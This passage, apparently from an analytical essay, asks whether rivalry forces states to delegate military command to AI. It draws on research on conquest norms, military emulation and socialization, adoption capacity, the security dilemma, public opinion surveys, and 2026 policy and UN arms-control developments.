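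The political scientist Dan Altman also challenges the norm explanation. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare but seizures of small areas continued. A norm against taking land by force ought to have discouraged both. Altman thinks the decline of war explains the difference, because trying to conquer a whole country means war, while seizing an island or a strip of border land may not.

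His later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book argues that before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often use a fait accompli, seizing a small region and then trying to avoid war. They sometimes misjudge the victim's response, and many wars since 1945 began this way. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, add that the land's material or ethnic value does little to explain these seizures. They trace many of them to officers seeking advancement, and argue that actors often take territory "to be seen seizing it". Such attacks are a poor test of whether the victim has modern armed forces.

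Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, tried to measure the norm's effect directly. They used data on claims by one state to another's territory between 1816 and 2001, and measured the norm by the treaties that states had signed. Some treaties forbid only the violent transfer of territory, while others require general respect for members' territorial integrity. As the general commitments spread, states made fewer new claims, and existing claims were less likely to end in conquest. But states made more new claims as the narrower commitments spread. Neither kind of commitment had a consistent effect on whether states used or threatened force over a claim.

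These results give the norm some support, though they depend heavily on how one measures it. They are also consistent with Altman's view, because states kept threatening and fighting over land while completing fewer conquests. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) lists several other changes in the same decades, including the declining economic value of land, freer trade, the spread of democracy and the higher costs of war in the industrial and nuclear ages. No study has cleanly separated the effects of these changes.

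The dispute matters for the compulsion argument because each explanation implies a different way conquest could return. If the norm keeps weak states alive, they are safe only as long as powerful states are willing to enforce it. If states avoid large conquests because they want to avoid large wars, anything that made such wars quick and easy could bring conquest back, and a big enough lead in military AI might do that.

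### The norm since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt to conquer a whole recognized state since Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It differed from the examples of modern conquest that Altman (2021) had given five months earlier in *The Future of Conquest*, which were Russia's seizure of Crimea and what China might do in the South China Sea. Fazal's expectations were more accurate. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an E-International Relations interview from the months after Russia took Crimea, she guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take all of Ukraine. Western governments did respond more strongly in 2022, with heavy sanctions and large deliveries of weapons.

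At the start of December 2026, Ukraine had lost territory but still conducted its own foreign policy, so by her definition it had not died. In 2014 she had suggested that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer between NATO and Russia. That would explain the attack without reference to how modern the Ukrainian army was.

Fazal has since grown more pessimistic, arguing in *Conquests Are Back* (2025) that the norm against conquest is crumbling and that small seizures may damage it more than attempts to take whole countries, because they provoke a weaker response. Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh drew little protest. Venezuela held a referendum in 2023 on taking territory from Guyana. President Trump has talked of acquiring Greenland, making Canada the 51st American state and taking over Gaza, and has declined to rule out force. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational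 to the World Order* adds Israel's efforts to annex parts of the West Bank and the Golan Heights. It also notes that American security commitments have historically upheld the ban on annexation, so the threats from Washington cast doubt on the ban's main guarantor. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see Trump's threats as a challenge to a principle dating to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928.

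Fazal thinks the norm against conquest still has some force, because governments that violate it feel obliged to make excuses. Vladimir Putin denies that Ukraine is a real state, and Rwanda denies any part in the war that its proxies are fighting in eastern Congo. She expects attempts at conquest as large as Russia's to remain rare, at least for now.

Most of the recent threats are also to a state's territory rather than its existence. Denmark would survive the loss of Greenland, and Trump's reasons for wanting the island have little to do with the quality of Denmark's targeting software. Even Guyana, which could lose two-thirds of its land, might keep its independence. Canada would die by Fazal's definition if the United States absorbed it, but the United States has not tried to do this by force.

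Most borders are also more peaceful than these cases suggest. Schultz estimates that 80 percent of neighboring pairs of states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, about 7 percent, had an active dispute in which either side had used or threatened force in the previous two decades. New disputes are very rare on borders that have gone twenty years without one. He therefore thinks that existing conflicts may well escalate, but that widespread new disputes over settled borders are the least likely outcome.

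Suppose states nonetheless began to die as often as they did before 1946, at about 0.7 percent a year. With today's 195 or so states, that would mean one or two deaths a year. If half of all states were laggards in AI and died twice as often as adopters, the ratio of adopters to laggards would take almost 150 years to double. If only laggards died, it would take about 50 years. For the ratio to double within ten years, as a fast-moving technology would seem to require, about seven states a year would have to die at the outset, all of them laggards. States have died at that pace during a world war. In 1940 alone, when there were far fewer states, Germany and the Soviet Union occupied or annexed eight smaller European states, though all eight later regained their independence.

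## How states copy one another's military practices

If rivals seldom destroy states that lack a military practice, the practice has to spread mainly by copying. Delegation to AI could become universal this way, without any state being destroyed, if governments watch one another closely and copy what succeeds. But governments also copy practices that have not yet helped any state win a war.

Emulation usually starts from fear of a rival, while socialization starts from what other governments and armies expect of a proper state. A government that buys interceptors because its neighbor has bombers is emulating. If it buys only four, to fly in its independence day parade, it is more likely conforming to those expectations.

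| | Under emulation | Under socialization |
|---|---|---|
| Who copies | States with a dangerous rival, earliest and most thoroughly | States with the most ties to other governments and armies, whether or not they face a threat |
| What they copy | Whatever lay behind a victory, including dull things such as supply and staff work | Whatever is visible and prestigious |
| When they copy | After a war shows what works, or when a rival arms | Once enough respected armies have the practice |

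The argument that rivalry compels states to delegate decisions to AI depends on emulation. Socialization could spread delegation just as widely, but a state that held out would lose some standing among its peers rather than be defeated in war. In practice the two mix. An officer who admires another state's victory may also attend that state's staff college, and *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) describes knowledge of new practices as spreading both through the example of innovating states and through cross-border social networks.

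### South American armies and the Prussian model

Foreign officers greatly admired the French army before Prussia and its German allies defeated it in 1870 and 1871. According to *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* (RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs"), every other European great power except Britain adopted the main features of the Prussian system within 25 years, which canceled Germany's advantage. Britain could wait more safely because it had a strong navy between itself and any invader. Prussia had itself borrowed heavily from Napoleon after he crushed its army in 1806.

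The political scientist João Resende-Santos (2007) extends Waltz's theory to explain such copying, using Argentina, Brazil and Chile as his cases. In the chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, he says Chile imported the Prussian army wholesale, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff, the body of officers that plans for war. Chile had just defeated Peru and Bolivia but feared a war with Argentina next. In a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Andrew Kirkendall thinks the book's main achievement is to show how much each of the three countries acted out of fear of the other two. Even winning made them less secure, because their wars revealed how badly their armies needed reform and the land they gained made their neighbors more hostile.

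Argentina's economy grew by about 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914, so it could have afforded to copy Chile at once, but it relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began its reforms. *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* quotes the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warning by 1896 that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". Many Argentines distrusted Germany by then because of its close ties to Chile. Argentina still adopted German methods, a choice that fear explains better than friendship.

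Brazil was the slowest, although the first two presidents of the republic, founded in 1889, were soldiers who knew how inadequate its forces were. Civilians had long distrusted the army, and Brazil's state governments were strong enough to block compulsory service. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that countries often fail to copy the leading powers promptly or uniformly. He argues that danger from abroad gives a country a reason to copy, but its ability to do so depends on how well its government can draw on society's resources.

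Three neighbors that feared one another copied the same model at very different speeds, and the slowest of them survived. This is good evidence that rivalry leads states to copy military practices, but rather weak evidence that they have to. It also covers only countries that felt threatened, so it cannot show what safer ones would have done. Colombia, Ecuador and El Salvador later learned Prussian methods secondhand from Chilean instructors they hired, even though El Salvador, at least, had nothing to fear from the armies of the far south.

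### Weapons as symbols

In *The Norms of War*, Theo Farrell traces military practice to norms, meaning shared beliefs about what is right and what works. Armies, governments and the public all help create these norms. Farrell includes beliefs about what works because armies can also hold them out of convention. In an earlier article, *Transnational Norms and Military Development* (2001), he studied Ireland, which had won its independence largely through guerrilla war. Its new army still modeled itself on the British army, though it lacked the money and equipment to fight that way.

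The sociologists Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman tried to measure such effects in *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons* (1996). They compare advanced weapons to flags. A new state acquires a flag because having one is part of being a state, not because it has a practical need for one. In the same way, many developing countries kept a single squadron of four or five advanced jets, too few to matter in most wars but enough to put on display. If weapons are symbols like flags, states with more ties to the rest of the world should own more of the prestigious ones, whatever dangers they face.

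To test this, Eyre and Suchman counted the supersonic aircraft, propeller aircraft and armored personnel carriers of countries that became independent from 1957 onward, leaving out the smallest. They measured a country's ties by how many intergovernmental organizations it had joined, and the danger it faced by how many countries it bordered and how much of its time since independence it had spent at war. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They found no effects for 1970, probably because most of these armies had changed little since colonial rule. In 1980 and 1990, countries with more experience of war had more weapons of all three kinds, but the number of bordering countries made no difference. Countries that belonged to more organizations also had more weapons in five of the six comparisons.

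The results therefore support both accounts, but there are two reasons to doubt the symbolic one. First, Eyre and Suchman expected organizational ties to matter for jets but not for armored personnel carriers, which have little prestige, yet they found the link for both. They suggest that any modern equipment may be symbolic, but that makes the explanation hard to refute. Second, they controlled for income per person but apparently not for population or the total size of the economy. Nigeria, for example, has joined more organizations than Togo and bought more armored vehicles, and its size may well explain both.

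Other research suggests that need explains only part of what states buy. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems*, note that states regularly import major weapons they do not need for their security, and consider status as a reason. *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?* similarly notes that many arms transfers do not follow the logic of the balance of power. The pattern may extend to alliances. According to *Following the Leader*, minor allies copy the leading power's standard form of alliance to raise their standing, even when a pact designed for their own situation would presumably suit them better.

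Eyre and Suchman suggest that norms travel partly through foreign officers at staff colleges. In a typical year, the US Army's Command and General Staff College had students from fifty or sixty countries. But such contact can change little. In *Imitation Game*, Laksmana (2019) found that Indonesia's armed forces employed thousands of American-trained officers during the Cold War without becoming Americanized. Only about 16 percent of the army's 677 generals had any American education or training, and it had no measurable effect on an officer's career. In Japan between 1868 and 1912, roughly half of 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, which significantly improved their chances of retiring at the highest ranks. The Japanese government hired foreign instructors under commercial contracts and so could decide what to take from them, whereas the American government trained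 Indonesians mainly to combat communism.

### Spiked helmets and officer training in Chile

Chile copied both the Prussian army's officer training and its spiked helmet. The training looks like emulation, because better-trained officers would help in a war with Argentina, while the helmet looks like socialization, because its spike would give no such help.

Chile's German instructors came before its German-style helmets, which favors emulation. The first instructors arrived in 1885, and *Chilean Spike Helmets* (Jara Franco, 2011) dates the uniform rules that ended the long French influence on Chilean dress to 1898 and 1905. If Chile had mainly wanted to look like a modern army, it could have ordered the helmets first, since they were cheaper and quicker to obtain than a trained officer corps. The helmets may also have had some military use, because Argentine observers could tell from them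 whose methods the Chileans were learning.

Sater and Herwig (1999) argue in *The grand illusion* that the Chilean army looked Prussian but was ill-fed, poorly equipped, corrupt and low on morale. Many of the German trainers made things worse by seeking profits from weapons sales and land deals. If this is right, Chile copied out of real fear but still got much of the appearance without the substance, since a uniform is much easier to copy than an honest supply service. Argentina then felt it had to match an army that was weaker than it looked. Emulation can therefore spread a practice between rivals even when it gives none of them much advantage.

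### Whether states can learn from results

To copy effective military practices, a state has to find out which ones work. Sharman doubts that armies can usually do this and names five conditions for learning: frequent feedback, circumstances that change slowly enough for old lessons to remain useful, clear causes of success and failure, incentives for people to learn, and an organization able to put the lessons into practice. Delegating command decisions to AI meets these conditions poorly, though some parts of military work meet them better.

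Armies have little evidence about which methods of command work, because most go decades without a major war. No state is publicly known to have let an AI system run a campaign, so a general staff has no case to study when judging whether this would work. Armies can learn much more about small, repeated decisions. For example, a drone unit in Ukraine may know by evening whether that morning's software update helped.

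Rapid change in AI makes the feedback less useful. Chile could spend thirty years copying the German army because that army remained recognizable throughout. Developers now replace leading AI models within months, so the language models that escalated simulated crises in 2024 were obsolete before most defense ministries could have acted on the results. Lessons about procedure, such as how long an officer needs to check a target, probably stay useful longer than lessons about any particular model.

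The causes of victory are hard to isolate even in conventional war. In the battles of 1898 to 1987, armies from richer countries generally fought better, soldier for soldier, than those from poorer ones, so an observer can easily credit the victor's methods with what its wealth achieved. The American forces that attacked Iran had Maven, but they also had satellites, aircraft and munitions that few countries could match. An officer watching from a third country could not easily tell how much Maven had contributed, and could tell even less about how it would have performed without officers to approve its proposals. Failures can be just as ambiguous. The American strike on the Iranian school may show that Maven was too fast, that somebody neglected a database, or both.

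Armies have the strongest incentive to learn in war, when their mistakes kill their own soldiers. In peacetime, an official may gain more from starting an AI program than from reporting that it has failed. Hegseth's instruction to treat delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment encourages commanders to adopt AI before they know whether it works. Some officers may instead have an incentive to ignore evidence that a system works if it would replace them or their staffs.

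Laksmana's comparison suggests that even a clear lesson is of little use to an army that cannot apply it. Automated command would require connected sensors, current data, engineers, and officers who can recognize when the system is wrong. The United States has much of this, but many smaller countries would have to buy the technology from abroad and hire foreign staff to maintain it.

Defenders of the compulsion argument can reply that Sharman's conditions are out of date. Continuous drone warfare now produces results every day, and a simulation can run a battle thousands of times, changing one factor at a time to isolate its effect. This is a good reply for tasks such as intercepting drones or guiding a weapon over the last kilometer, where success is easy to count. It is much weaker for command, because a simulated enemy does only what its designers thought to include, and they have little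 data on how a real government would react to an attack chosen by an AI system. The AI commander that Chinese researchers built has directed whole campaigns in the laboratory, but its success there predicts success in war only to the extent that the laboratory resembles war.

States that cannot learn which practices work may still delegate decisions to AI because respected armies do, because a contractor is persuasive, or because they have misread another state's victory. If states learn poorly, delegation is less likely to spread because it works, but it could still spread for these other reasons. That may be more worrying, because nothing would weed out bad systems until they were used against a real enemy.

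### Which states can adopt

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the West Point experiment, sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that who copies an innovation depends largely on its cost and on how much an organization must change to use it. Costs are lower when the technology also has civilian buyers. Change is harder for organizations that are old, experiment little, or define their job by the tools they use rather than the goal they serve. Few navies operate aircraft carriers because they require a great deal of money and reorganization. Suicide bombing is cheap, but the Provisional IRA, an armed group with its own established methods, never adopted it.

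By this reasoning, small drones should spread quickly and widely, because each costs a few hundred dollars and uses civilian parts. They have reached poor states and rebel groups as well as great powers. Using them well also requires repair shops, specialists in jamming and commanders who know how to use the images. E-IR's *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites Farrell and Terry Terriff's view that major military change occurs when new technology is combined with reorganization. Many armies could therefore own drones for years before they fight much differently.

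Automated command should spread more slowly and to fewer states. The software may be affordable, especially if a ministry can adapt a commercial model, but the sensors and networks that feed it are expensive. The organizational change would be an even bigger obstacle, because it would affect staff officers' work, how they are promoted and who answers for mistakes. Today's strongest armies may not be the first to adopt it, since a younger force, or one that war has already forced to reorganize, might find the change easier than an old and successful one.

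Horowitz also stresses that states unable to adopt an innovation can ally with a state that has it, develop a countermeasure or try to stay neutral. A small country might, for example, jam an automated force's communications without automating its own headquarters. Unless someone shows that all such alternatives fail, they count against the claim that rivalry leaves states no real choice.

Adoption-capacity theory explains deliberate reforms better than it explains a gradual drift into approving AI proposals by reflex, because the drift requires no new budget or reorganization. But this drift seems more likely in choosing targets, where there are hundreds of proposals to review, than in deciding whether to open a second front.

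### Results or announcements

The best recent examples of states copying a proven practice involve drones. Russia began using Iranian Shahed attack drones against Ukraine in 2022 and then built its own version. In July 2025 the Pentagon displayed LUCAS, an American drone modeled on the Shahed. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. These are fairly clear cases of emulation, because the United States copied Iran and Russia copied Ukraine after the drones had proved useful in combat. But they are not clear cases of delegating decisions to AI, since the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person has chosen. The Americans mainly copied a cheap way to attack distant targets.

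There is less evidence that states copy one another's use of AI in command on the basis of results. The Pentagon had some results, including the 18th Airborne Corps's work with Maven, when it issued its strategy in January 2026. But Maven's most prominent demonstration came later, in the war with Iran. The strategy's claim that delay is more dangerous than error was a forecast. In China, Norinco presented its DeepSeek-based vehicle within weeks of the release that made DeepSeek famous. That was hardly enough time to show that the model improved the vehicle, though Norinco could still benefit from the publicity.

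The war with Iran has since given other armies a more substantial example to copy. An army that copied it closely would buy software to find and rank targets, and keep officers to approve the strikes. The war did not test removing those officers, but some governments may do so anyway, particularly if they believe a rival already has. An exaggerated announcement could therefore prompt a real response, as with Argentina and the Chilean army.

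Socialization could also favor restraint, if enough governments came to see human control as part of a proper army. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Agreement has been harder to reach since. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

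## When one state's automation threatens another: the security dilemma

A government may want people to stay in charge of its weapons but refuse to promise this because it fears that its rivals would break the same promise. If many governments reason this way, they may all delegate decisions to AI even though none of them wants to. This would be a security dilemma, and the clearest case of rivalry forcing states to delegate, because it can happen without an aggressor.

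In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argues that a state that arms for its own protection usually makes some other state less safe, whereas a householder who bars his windows alarms only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever the British intended, that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's work, calls the result a spiral, in which states that seek only security end up in competition and sometimes at war.

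Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. It didn't mention the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis. An official who asks only whether his country or its rival will automate first also overlooks the possibility that neither will.

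Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the fear of being the only one to hold back. Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both sides keep people in charge, 3 if it alone delegates, 2 if both delegate and 1 if only the rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2.

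If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, with a payoff of −6 instead of 1, the government has to be almost 90 percent sure that its rival will also hold back (*p* > 8/9). If it would most prefer to delegate alone, no degree of trust is enough in a single round, though repeated dealings can still make restraint worthwhile.

Jervis thinks the security dilemma depends mainly on how much a state would lose if others exploited it. States that could survive a surprise attack have time to see what others do before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Because conquest has become rare, most governments today are closer to Britain's position than to Austria's. They could let a rival automate its headquarters first and see how well that works.

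### Four situations

The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, meaning whether taking territory is easier or harder than holding it, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis combines these two conditions into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists, but arms protect their owner more than they threaten others, so cautious states can find policies that suit them all. |
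| **Preparations look different** | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can buy defensive arms and will have some warning if a neighbor does not. | Doubly safe. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an aggressor gives itself away. |

Jervis thinks that most of history comes closest to the situation in which defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive preparations look alike. European leaders before 1914 acted as if they were in the doubly dangerous situation. They believed that attack had a great advantage, although the weapons of the time strongly favored defense, and they raced to mobilize first. Governments could make a similar mistake about AI, since no war has yet shown whether automated command helps the attacker or the defender more.

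Uncrewed air defense is the easiest use of AI to classify, and it mostly belongs in the doubly safe situation. A gun like Phalanx fires only at things already flying toward it and cannot reach another country's cities, so a navy can let it fire by itself without giving anyone a new reason to arm. But a defensive weapon can also shield an attack, as in 1973, when Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. Jervis also points out that nuclear weapons reverse the usual logic. A state that could protect its cities from nuclear missiles would no longer fear retaliation, so its rivals would see the shield as a threat to their second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack).

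Drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with little human direction, are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Drones that can stop a column of tanks at the border can also attack across it. In Ukraine, drones have made it dangerous for either army to move in the open near the front, which mostly helps the side holding ground. But in June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and hit bombers on the ground. Against exposed and valuable targets, cheap drones may favor whoever strikes first. A short range would normally reassure a neighboring state, but much less so if trucks can carry the drones close to their targets.

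Of all kinds of military automation, automated command tells outsiders the least about a state's intentions. Planning software has no range to measure, and it could help a general organize either an invasion or a retreat. It is dangerous because it shortens crises. If one headquarters can prepare a large strike in minutes, its rival may put its own forces on alert sooner and remove officers from its own command procedures to save time. The mobilization races of 1914 reduced the time for negotiation in a similar way. However, faster command may help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker chooses the date and can spend months planning with ordinary staff officers, while a surprised defender must respond at once. If so, the security dilemma created by automated command is fairly mild.

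### Why outsiders cannot see who decides

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether an officer must approve a drone's strike. That can depend on a software setting, which an update could change on thousands of drones overnight and change back before an inspector arrived. Few armed forces would let a rival read their code, because it would reveal how to jam or deceive their weapons. Even full access might not show whether a weapon would wait for approval, since engineers cannot yet reliably predict how a large neural network will behave by examining it.

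Human control can also shrink while the software stays the same, if officers start approving targets by reflex. Their formal authority doesn't change, so a spy who stole the regulations would learn nothing about the shift.

A rival can see a few signs of how much a state has delegated to AI. If a drone goes on choosing targets after jamming has cut its radio link, nobody is approving its choices. A very small headquarters staff suggests heavy use of AI, though a person on a staff of twenty using Maven could still be making the decisions. Records like those the Senate committee wants the Pentagon to keep would help more, but only if a government were willing to show them to a rival and the rival believed they were genuine.

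Without good evidence, governments guess, and cautious ones assume the worst. President Trump asserted in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his 5 June order to speed up military AI, that America's competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he offered no evidence. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other governments regulate it, which suggests that Washington would like to know more. The order provides for a classified annex, so Chinese analysts have a similar problem finding out the American rules.

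A state can look threatening when it tries to find out what a rival could do to it. Jervis describes a state that wants to keep its missile submarines safe, so it studies how to hunt submarines to learn what its rival might be able to do. The rival sees only research into hunting submarines. A country that builds an autonomous swarm to test its own defenses would alarm its neighbors in much the same way.

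### Fear, ambition and domestic interests

An arms race does not prove that there is a security dilemma, because states may race when at least one of them wants to expand. Russia has invaded Ukraine, so Ukraine is not mistaking a fearful neighbor for an aggressor when it develops autonomous drones. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy". Ukrainian promises to keep people in control of drones would be very unlikely to persuade Russia to withdraw.

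An arms race may also continue because people at home benefit from it. Contractors want sales, officers want commands, and a politician may want a factory in his district. Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for peaceful states to cooperate, because they value arms for reasons other than safety. If two countries buy AI command systems mainly to please their suppliers, each may justify its purchases by pointing to the other, but neither would stop buying if the other did.

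One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what a government would do if its rival credibly slowed down. A frightened government would slow down too, though perhaps not immediately. An ambitious one would try to use its lead, and one dominated by its contractors would carry on much as before.

The remedy depends on what drives the race. If states are driven by fear, they can reassure each other through measures such as inspections, limits on the most threatening systems and a preference for plainly defensive weapons. If a state wants to expand, reassurance may invite it to attack, and its neighbors need strong defenses and allies. If domestic interests drive the race, the useful measures are at home, such as independent testing and tighter control of budgets.

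Most real rivalries involve both fear and ambition. Jervis thinks that the German navy before 1914 was meant for use against Britain, and also that the British navy threatened Germany. Mistaking one motive for the other is dangerous, because confronting a frightened state makes it arm faster, while conciliating an ambitious one gives it time. The compulsion argument applies to the frightened state and to the ambitious state's neighbors, but not to the ambitious state itself, which has a choice, or to a government that is mainly serving its suppliers.

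### Surveys on rivals' weapons

Voters might restrain governments from pursuing autonomous weapons, but news about rivals could weaken that restraint. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested this most directly, in a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. Information that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. Both results fit the security dilemma, in which people would prefer that everyone hold back but do not want to hold back alone. But if news about allies also raises support, fear cannot be the whole explanation, since few Americans expect an ally such as Britain to attack them.

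Two opinion polls found more support for military AI when the question supposed that other countries already had it or were developing it. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup poll in which 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. In an older Brookings survey of internet users, 30 percent supported developing AI for warfare and 39 percent opposed it. When the question supposed that adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it.

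Support rose by similar amounts in the two polls, 14 points in one and 15 in the other, and in both a 9-point deficit became a lead of 20 or 21 points. However, Gallup apparently asked the same people both questions instead of assigning the questions at random, and the second question may have hinted at the answer. Respondents could also approve of a weapon without having to pay for it.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that Michael Horowitz's earlier experiments had varied only conditions that favor autonomous weapons, such as danger to American soldiers, and had left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz denied that this made the study biased in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter's point also applies to questions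 about rivals. Researchers could test the security dilemma more fully by telling some people that a rival had given up such weapons and seeing whether support fell.

Other findings suggest that fear of rivals is only one influence among several. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to public support, though they asked about using the weapons, not building them. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more favorable to military AI, as were people with hawkish views, but the best predictor was whether someone thought AI was beneficial. These correlations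 don't show that distrust caused the support.

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the uses of AI that Jungherr and colleagues asked about in all nine countries. Some of this opposition may last even if rivals go ahead, since Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction. The surveys are good evidence that a rival's weapons make it easier for an American government to build its own, but much weaker evidence about delegation, because voters who want their country to have the weapons may still want an officer to control them.

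### The reasons governments give

Trump's June order is the fullest recent statement of why the United States is speeding up its adoption of AI. He names no rival country in it but refers to rivals repeatedly. He wants to keep "technical overmatch" against adversaries and competitors, and says that competitors kept deploying military AI while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. He also argues that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, and that earlier administrations left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that agencies must meet "surging demand" for AI.

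Several of these reasons, such as the wish for more than one supplier, would apply even to a country without enemies. The order directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Coming after the dispute with Anthropic, these provisions seem to be a response to conflict with suppliers at least as much as to China.

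Like Hegseth's strategy, the order speeds up adoption but delegates no particular decision to AI. It requires that systems be controllable, which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected, and it keeps commanders accountable. The order therefore does not prove that rivalry has forced Washington to take officers out of decisions.

China has apparently published no comparable order. Its 2019 defense white paper warned of a growing technological gap with the leading militaries and gave this as a reason to modernize. In a 2021 position paper for the UN weapons talks, China urged countries, especially large ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Trump's order promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Officials in Beijing could reasonably read that as a bid for the absolute advantage China had warned against, even if Trump wanted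 only to keep America safe.

Stated reasons can show which arguments a government expects to persuade its audience, and through an order, a government also tells thousands of subordinates what to assume. But these reasons cannot show what would have happened without the rival, because a government would call its program defensive even if it were acting out of ambition or to help its contractors. Private documents are somewhat better evidence, since officials writing privately have less reason to pose, though the Seistan memorandum was internal and still left out the option of mutual restraint. The best evidence would be conduct, such as a government slowing its program after a rival had slowed, but neither the United States nor China has yet slowed enough to give the other much opportunity to respond in this way.

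What governments say can also worsen the dilemma. Jervis observed that a lead in nuclear missiles brings bargaining power mainly if both sides believe it does. He thought the United States could reduce the value of a Soviet lead by patiently insisting that extra missiles were a waste of money. Officials who talk of AI dominance do the opposite by telling other governments that a lead in AI is worth having before anyone has shown what it can do.

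### The UN talks of November 2026

The most direct way to ease a security dilemma is an agreement that binds everyone. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. Before the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

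They did not succeed. On the first day, a Russian dispute over observers' rights delayed the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia for the lack of a mandate for formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

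This outcome shows that at least one major military power would not start negotiating and that another was reluctant, but not that governments in general feel unable to give up autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want, and activists noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty.

Russia's refusal also does not fit the security dilemma well. A government that armed only out of fear would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should at least want to find out whether its rivals would accept inspections. Russia may have concluded that nobody could verify such a treaty, and then fear could still explain its position. But it is also using such weapons in a war of conquest, and ABC News describes both Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop them.

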